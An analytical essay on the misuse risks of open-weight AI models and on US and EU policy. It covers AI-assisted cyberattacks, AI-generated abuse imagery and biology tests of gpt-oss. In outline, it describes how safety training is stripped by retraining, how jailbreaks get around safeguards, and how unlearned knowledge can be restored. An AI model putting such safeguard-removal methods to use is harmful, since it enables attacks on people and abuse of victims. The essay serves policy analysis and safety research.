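| Can defenders adapt? | Yes, with the same models, if users install the fixes | Only with difficulty | Slowly, through vaccines and checks on DNA orders |

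### Cyberattacks with open models

Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that open models added little risk in automated bug finding, partly because defenders could use them too. That was reasonable for the models of the time, and some people still think it holds. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos. AISLE, the firm behind the OpenSSL discoveries, claims that its own system beats Mythos on several tests. But what a specialist firm can do with a well-built system is a poor guide to what criminals could do without models like Mythos.

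Criminals have used open models for years, mostly for modest purposes. In 2023 somebody sold access to WormGPT, a chatbot built on the open-weight model GPT-J for writing fraudulent emails. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described a malicious program called LameHug and linked it, with moderate confidence, to the Russian hacking group APT28. The program used an open-weight Qwen model to generate commands for collecting documents and information from infected computers. A competent programmer could have written those commands in advance, so the model probably added little.

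Some reports of open-weight models being misused are weaker evidence than they first appear. In August 2025 the security firm ESET announced that it had discovered ransomware that used OpenAI's gpt-oss to write its code. Researchers at New York University then explained that it was their own experiment. A year later the security firm Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Axios does not name the model the agents used, and open-source agent software can also run on a closed model.

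Nobody appears to have publicly traced a real attack to GLM-5.3. That is only weak evidence against the most alarming predictions, because the best-documented attacks tend to involve closed models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing most of the work. Anthropic knew this because the attack ran on its own service, and it banned the accounts. If the group had used downloaded weights, no developer would have had records to examine. Keeping the weights closed did not prevent the misuse, but it let Anthropic interrupt it.

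Epoch AI reports that some people have made a similar argument about closed models, pointing out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that no catastrophe followed its launch. But OpenAI ran filters around GPT-5.5, so the lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence about a model that anyone can run without filters.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, security researcher Joshua Saxe says he thinks no single task holds back most of the criminal economy. A privately run agent could help criminals with many tasks at once, from breaking into a network to spreading through it, and one person could supervise several agents. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported the same worry among other researchers in June, mainly because GLM-5.2 was cheap.

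If Saxe is right, bug-finding tests understate the danger, and long simulated attacks are a better guide. GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of Irregular's 13 scenarios, so it still fails in most long attacks. However, it did not refuse any of the tasks, and a person directing an attack can try again when it fails.

Open-weight models therefore add more to the risk of cyberattack than they did in 2024. The added risk is probably largest from moderately skilled groups, which can rent servers and direct an agent but could not have built a browser attack themselves. Defenders have better prospects against cyberattacks than against the other two kinds of misuse, because they can patch software.

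### Abusive images

The best-documented harm from open models involves images. Stability AI, a London company, released the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022. The accompanying code included a filter against sexual images, which users could switch off on their own machines. Many people then trained the model further to produce pornography, including images of real people who had not agreed to it.

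In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark web forum in a single month. Its analysts examined the 11,108 they thought most likely to be illegal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. Offenders worked mostly with open models such as Stable Diffusion on their own computers, where no company could detect the misuse. Some had adapted models to produce new images of children who had already been abused.

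The charity found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before. It is hard to say how many came from open models, and better video generators, both open and closed, will have contributed to the increase.

The evidence of marginal risk is much stronger here than for cyberattacks. People could fake such pictures before 2022, but each one took skill and time. Open models let people without skill make thousands. An image also injures the person it depicts as soon as it circulates, without its maker having to get past any defences. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues reached a similar judgment about sexual images of adults, finding that open models had added a substantial risk.

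Platforms detect known child abuse images by comparing each upload with a list of digital fingerprints. This check misses newly generated pictures because they are not on the list. Police also have to work out whether a picture shows a real child who needs rescuing.

Developers have tried to correct their models, but this has had little effect on copies already in circulation. Stability AI removed most sexual images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022. Many users complained and kept using the first version. Runway withdrew version 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, but people had already made many copies and adaptations. The same month, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that create fake nude pictures. The sites had drawn more than 200 million visits in six months, and according to the complaint, their technology came partly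 from open models.

Closed systems can produce the same harm. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, many of real people. Musk's companies restricted the feature after governments protested. Stability AI could not have restricted copies of Stable Diffusion that people had already downloaded.

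### Biology and the gpt-oss tests

The evidence on biological weapons comes mostly from tests of what models know, which are weak evidence of what a person could do in a laboratory. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested, but that test did not measure whether the answers were correct.

Early studies often left out the comparison that Kapoor and colleagues ask for. In a classroom exercise at MIT in 2023, students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour and got worrying suggestions about pandemic viruses. The exercise had no comparison group using only a search engine. Studies that included such a group found little difference. The research organisation RAND reported in January 2024 that teams with a chatbot wrote attack plans no more workable than those of teams with only the internet.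 OpenAI tested 100 people the same month and found a slight gain from GPT-4 that could have been due to chance. Both studies used models that are now far out of date, and neither involved laboratory work.

In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019, to run more safety tests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how its researchers assumed that a capable attacker would retrain the model, so they retrained it themselves and tried to make it as dangerous as they could. They trained one version, which could search the web, on biology problems and another on hacking puzzles.

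The retrained model still did worse than o3, OpenAI's best closed model that spring, in both fields. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which it requires stronger safeguards. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss added little in cybersecurity and perhaps slightly more in biology. OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025.

The biology results were closer than that summary suggests. Zhang reports that gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. The strongest argument for releasing gpt-oss was therefore that comparable open models already existed. This is a proper use of marginal risk, but it also shifts the baseline, because any later developer can cite gpt-oss in the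 same way.

OpenAI deserves credit for testing a retrained version, since an attacker could remove the safeguards in the released model. But it was judging its own product against its own threshold, and a test of knowledge cannot show whether a beginner would succeed in the laboratory. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the Mila institute in Montreal, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The same month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state weapons programme.

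OpenAI's tests measured what its own staff could get gpt-oss to do in 2025, but anyone with a copy of the model can try again with later methods.

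## Laws and proposals on releasing model weights

No American law required OpenAI to test gpt-oss before releasing it, or to withhold it if the tests went badly. In 2026, American companies and officials argued about whether developers of open-weight models should keep that freedom. The European Union already had a law with separate rules for open models.

### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

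In July 2026 some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations responded with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and CrowdStrike, which had found the security flaws in DeepSeek-R1's code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign.

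The signatories compare open weights to open source software, which now supports most of the internet. They argue that start-ups and universities can build on an advanced model without training one, and that customers can keep control of their data. They concede that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar strength, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

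Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied within days that Anthropic had never asked for a ban. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, which it could do in secret without ever releasing the model. He also fears that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks that open weights may make this worse, because nobody can monitor or withdraw them, but that banning American businesses from using them would not stop criminals.

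| Question | The signatories | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Should the government ban open weights? | No | No |
| Do they give customers more access and control? | Yes | Yes |
| Do they increase competition? | Yes, among chips, cloud services and applications as well as models | Yes, at least for some uses |
| What about distillation? | It is a normal technique, and the law should target only unlawful copying | The government should stop industrial-scale operations by targeted means |
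| Do they make safeguards easier to develop? | Yes, because many researchers can look for flaws | Not necessarily |
| Does broad access favour defenders? | Yes, at least in cybersecurity | Attackers may well gain more, especially in biology |
| What should happen before a release? | No premature restrictions, and protections tied to demonstrated harm | Mandatory tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed |

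Much of the disagreement about attack and defence comes from the examples each side has in mind. The signatories write about cybersecurity and do not discuss biology. Amodei's main example is a pandemic virus. He fears that a capable model could help someone make one quickly from widely available materials, while a defence would take years. Both could be right, since programmers can patch software and Hugging Face used an open model to investigate an attack, but the H5N1 dispute showed how long a vaccine takes to reach people.

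Arditi and colleagues needed the weights to discover that a model's refusals depend on a single pattern. This discovery is useful to anyone designing better safety training, but attackers also learned from it what to remove.

The demand for "demonstrated harms" is the weakest part of the letter, because by the time a released model is shown to be dangerous, nobody can take it back. Amodei's alternative is better suited to a decision that can't be reversed, though it depends on tests that can detect the danger before release.

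Both sides have a financial interest in the policies they recommend. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, Microsoft and Dell sell computing services or equipment, and several smaller signatories build products on other companies' models. Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells closed models, which cheap open ones undercut. He also wants to keep powerful chips out of China, which would reduce Nvidia's sales, and to stop distillation, which would weaken some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. Anthropic already tests its models, so mandatory testing would cost it relatively little. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but denied that this was ever his goal.

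### The European Union's rules

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers must document a model for regulators, give companies that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open models have only the last two duties. This exemption makes sense because people can examine published weights but can't read the training data from them.

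To qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and pass on the model. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 add that the developer may not charge for the model. Licences that allow only research, or that require large companies to get separate permission, do not qualify. Meta's Llama 2 would not have qualified because its licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission.

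This condition excludes a larger share of American models than Chinese ones. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, reports that 81% of Chinese releases with more than 20 billion weights carry the permissive MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, against 29% of American ones. Newer Chinese licences that make large companies negotiate separately would also fail the condition.

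The exemption also ends if a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, test it against attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, whether or not the weights are open.

A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at six for every weight that works on a token, multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1, uses about 37 billion of its weights on each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives

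$$6 \times (3.7\times10^{10}) \times (1.48\times10^{13}) \approx 3.3\times10^{24},$$

or about a third of the threshold. Efficient design can therefore keep a strong model below the line. The Commission can still classify such a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, but it would have to notice the danger first. A model can also gain dangerous abilities from further training, as GLM-5.3 did.

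The duties that apply before release work well enough for open models. Incident reporting is harder, because a developer may never learn what people do with copies they run on their own machines. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, but downloaded copies will still work.

The Act also places a developer's duties on anyone who significantly modifies a model (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). The Commission's guidelines generally set the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing safety training takes a tiny fraction of that, so people who do it will rarely reach the threshold.

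### American policy

The Trump administration has mostly encouraged open weights and left developers to decide whether to release them. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called open models valuable for innovation and recommended improving start-ups' and academics' access to computing power. It also told CAISI to assess advanced models for national security risks. By May 2026 Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had all voluntarily agreed to let CAISI test models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

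On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It calls for a classified process to measure models' hacking abilities, and the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing. It also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, which could help with the repair problem that Project Glasswing exposed.

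The order does not mention open models. Officials briefed companies on the detailed rules on 4 August but did not publish them, so reports that open models are exempt rely on unnamed sources. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the rules cover only closed models, exempting open models from every country. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* emphasises the exemption of Chinese models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese state news report based on American media, describes an exemption for American open models. These accounts are compatible if the programme covers only closed American models. The White House had not released the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

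The exemption made little difference to Chinese laboratories, since a voluntary American programme could not have forced Z.ai to submit anything. CAISI can test their models after release, as it did with GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The exemption mattered more for American developers of open models, because the government might have persuaded them to take part. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials were considering adding open models later. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, WIRED reported on 12 August that the plan was to do so once open models match the most advanced closed ones. The government had not published any such change by then.

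The secrecy also has drawbacks. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that customers will not know which tests were run on a model or what counted as a pass. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports criticism that Washington may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the tests but none to hide how the programme works. His view is close to Kerckhoffs's advice to keep the key secret but not the system.

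Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, argued that a compulsory regime would be out of date within 48 hours. He also wants the rest of the world to adopt American open models, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

In September a House subcommittee approved the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which Rep. Gabe Evans (2026) sponsored. The bill would have the Commerce Department promote American open models by identifying barriers to their use and working with companies. According to *GT Voice*, an opinion column in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the department would also have to warn the public regularly about the risks of models from "foreign adversaries". The column calls this a double standard. The Manhattan Institute notes that some of this year's largest American open models are built on Chinese ones, so a warning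 based on nationality would leave users unsure which products it covers.

The bill's prospects worsened after the November elections, although it may suit both parties. If it does not pass both chambers before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

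Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would do more to regulate releases. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a version that would require companies training the most capable models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept checks by independent organisations. The obligations depend on what a system can do. Lau and colleagues report that the bill's Democratic author, Lori Trahan, is strengthening it and may proceed without her Republican co-author.

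In the meantime the administration relies on a voluntary accord that it signed with leading AI companies in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026 and have minimum internal controls in place a month later. Nvidia and Meta, which both release open weights, signed the accord. The milestones concern the companies' own controls, and an auditor hired by Nvidia cannot see what happens to a model after people download it.

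### Between full release and none

Developers and governments have several options between publishing the weights at once and never publishing them.

| Design | Benefit it keeps | Risk it lowers | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing open and closed models before release | All the benefits of openness, for models that pass | Release of a model whose dangers were detectable | Tests miss an ability, or developers stay out |
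| Staged release | All the benefits, after a delay | Attacks before defenders are ready | The delay is too short, or a rival releases an equal model |
| Structured access | Use of the model and some outside scrutiny | Misuse that the owner can spot and stop | The weights leak, or the owner keeps critics out |
| Filtering training data | Open weights for almost every use | Dangerous knowledge that retraining could bring back | Users supply the missing knowledge |
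| Modular training | Open weights without selected abilities | The same, with the ability kept for approved users | Knowledge spreads into the released part |
| Export controls on chips | Free use of models already released | A hostile government overtaking the United States | Smuggling, rented chips and efficient designs |
| Risk zones (Tse and colleagues) | Full release of low-risk models | Open release of the most dangerous ones | The developer judges its own model |
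| Antitrust relief for scheduled releases (Manhattan Institute) | Low prices and competition | Dependence on Chinese developers | Laboratories decline the offer or release weak models |

Several of these designs can work together, and some depend on others. Testing, for example, only helps if somebody decides what to do with a model that fails.

### Testing before release

Tse and colleagues recommend testing open models the way OpenAI tested gpt-oss, by first trying to make them dangerous. The tampering methods they list include retraining, editing the weights directly and merging the model with another one. Tests of the unmodified model show only the minimum an attacker could get out of it.

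They also argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. An invented example shows why. Suppose tests miss a dangerous ability in one model out of ten. The owner of a closed model discovers the problem after a month of misuse and switches the ability off. An open model stays useful to criminals for 18 months. To limit the expected period of misuse to the same length, tests of the open model would have to miss the ability in only

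$$\frac{0.10 \times 1}{18} \approx 0.6\%$$

of cases. No tester can promise that, so a lower threshold is a reasonable substitute.

Amodei would exempt less capable models from testing, including those of start-ups and universities, which answers the objection that tests would overwhelm small developers. But he writes that testing must be global to be effective, so China would have to agree. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because a pandemic would hurt China too. Without such an agreement, tests in one country would hold back that country's open developers, while everyone could still download foreign models.

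### Staged release and structured access

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, citing the danger of misuse. It published a small version in February, two larger ones over the following months and the full model in November. In August, before OpenAI released the full model, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own replication of it. No serious harm followed from either release, but the episode showed that a developer can delay access to a model only while others can't or won't build an equivalent.

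Z.ai's delay for GLM-5.3 was much shorter, at two weeks, and Tse and colleagues cite that release as a good example. Such a delay helps with software flaws but does much less for abusive images or biological weapons, because a few extra weeks is not enough time to develop a defence against them.

Structured access loses more of the benefits of openness. The owner can give researchers special permission to study the model, and could even let them record and change activations on its servers. Companies can use the model but can't run it privately, move it to a cheaper host or sell a rival version, so most of the effect that open weights would have on market power is lost. The owner also decides who may examine the model. Companies that signed ETSI's non-disclosure agreement could see the TETRA ciphers, but they did not tell the public that one of the ciphers was weak.

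Structured access does not prevent misuse either. Tse and colleagues note that customers can sometimes remove a closed model's safeguards through the training services its owner offers, though the owner can still cancel their accounts.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers can try to make the weights safer by training a finished model to refuse certain requests or forget certain facts, but the effect rarely lasts. Tse and colleagues cite work in which retraining a model on as few as ten unrelated examples restored "forgotten" knowledge, so the earlier training had hidden the knowledge without deleting it.

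Filtering the data before training begins has worked better. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts on dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models did just as well on unrelated tasks. They also resisted further training on 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, holding out far longer than models that had only been trained to forget it. However, they could use the dangerous information when the researchers put it into a prompt.

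Filtering training data suits biology better than hacking. A developer can drop specialist papers on viruses without making the model much worse for most customers, but attacking a program takes largely the same knowledge as writing one. GLM-5.3's hacking ability also came from practice after the main training, which filtering would not have prevented. The evidence is mixed, since a version of the method failed on gpt-oss.

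Modular training tries to preserve dangerous knowledge while keeping it out of the public model. In one approach, texts on a dangerous subject change only a reserved part of the weights during training. The developer deletes that part from the public version and keeps the complete model for users such as approved vaccine researchers. Amodei cites work of this kind by Anthropic and the research company AE Studio as a possible way to make open weights safer.

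According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have shown that modular training works only in small models. It could fail if the developer mislabels some of the dangerous texts, because the rest of the model would then learn from them. A determined group could also train the missing ability back in, which would take more work than removing a model's refusals but probably less than training a model from scratch. If modular training works in full-size models, though, it would keep more of the benefits of openness than any other way of withholding a dangerous ability.

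### Export controls

Governments can try to control the export of weights or of the chips that developers need to produce them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted open weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, before most of it took effect.

Export licensing depends on the seller knowing who the buyer is, but publishing weights exports them to everyone. A government could require developers to get a licence before publishing, as the Dutch government did with Fouchier's flu paper. In the United States, this would probably cause the same free speech dispute as the rules on encryption software did, and courts have not settled whether weights count as speech. A licence requirement would also not affect foreign developers.

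Chip controls avoid this problem because chips are physical goods from few suppliers. Amodei argues that China cannot build models stronger than America's without American chips, since stronger models generally need more computing power. The controls would not affect existing open models, but they could slow the release of new ones from China. That would reduce competition, a drawback that anyone who supports the controls for safety reasons should take into account.

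Export controls on chips have been leaky. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then. In November the department moved to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. Distillation also lets a developer with fewer chips get closer to the leading developers. Even perfect controls would not have recalled GLM-5.3 or stopped people from running it on hardware they already had.

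### Z.ai's own framework

Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote the November 2026 framework. Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider where people could run a model, who could use it, what it could do after retraining, and how well society could withstand the harm. The developer then puts the model in one of three zones.

A developer can release a green-zone model with open weights if even versions without safeguards carry an acceptable risk. For a yellow-zone model, the developer should use staged release, structured access or downloads for approved users only. For a red-zone model, it should suspend the release. If a model is found to belong in the red zone after its weights are public, the framework can offer only measures taken by others, such as the websites that host copies.

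A leading Chinese developer has agreed in writing that some models should not have open weights. But the framework is voluntary, sets no numerical threshold for open models, and gives nobody the power to overrule a developer who chooses the wrong zone.

Tse and colleagues' advice on marginal risk reserves the most intensive testing and outside audits for open models that exceed the best closed ones. That would have excluded GLM-5.3, which trailed the leading American models, even though criminals probably had no stronger hacking model that they could run without filters. Open models should instead be compared with what attackers can actually use.

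Tse and colleagues leave out the risk of people losing control of an AI system because they see no substantial evidence that open release increases it. Amodei is more concerned, and lists models with bad goals among the things tests should look for.

### Antitrust relief in exchange for open releases

The Manhattan Institute proposes antitrust protection for laboratories that release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model has passed an independent risk test. The leading American laboratories want this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation. American open releases are currently occasional, so companies that want to build on them cannot plan ahead.

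Its security argument rests partly on NIST tests from 2025. When testers used common tricks to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, while American models complied with 8%. The institute suggests that the weakness may be deliberate, but a developer that did less safety training would get the same result. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so open weights need not mean weak defences.

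The institute admits that the range of models strong enough to compete but safe enough to publish may be narrow. The best open models trail the closed ones by only a few months in hacking ability, so a year-old American model would attract few users, and a newer one might be dangerous.

The bargain could increase or reduce competition. Scheduled releases would let more companies sell access to American models, which would push prices down. Cooperation against distillation would slow the Chinese developers who have done most to lower prices, and security meetings between rivals would give them a chance to discuss other things. The bargain is optional, unlike the 1956 settlement, which forced AT&T to license its patents. A laboratory that expects to lose more from open releases than it gains from legal protection can refuse.
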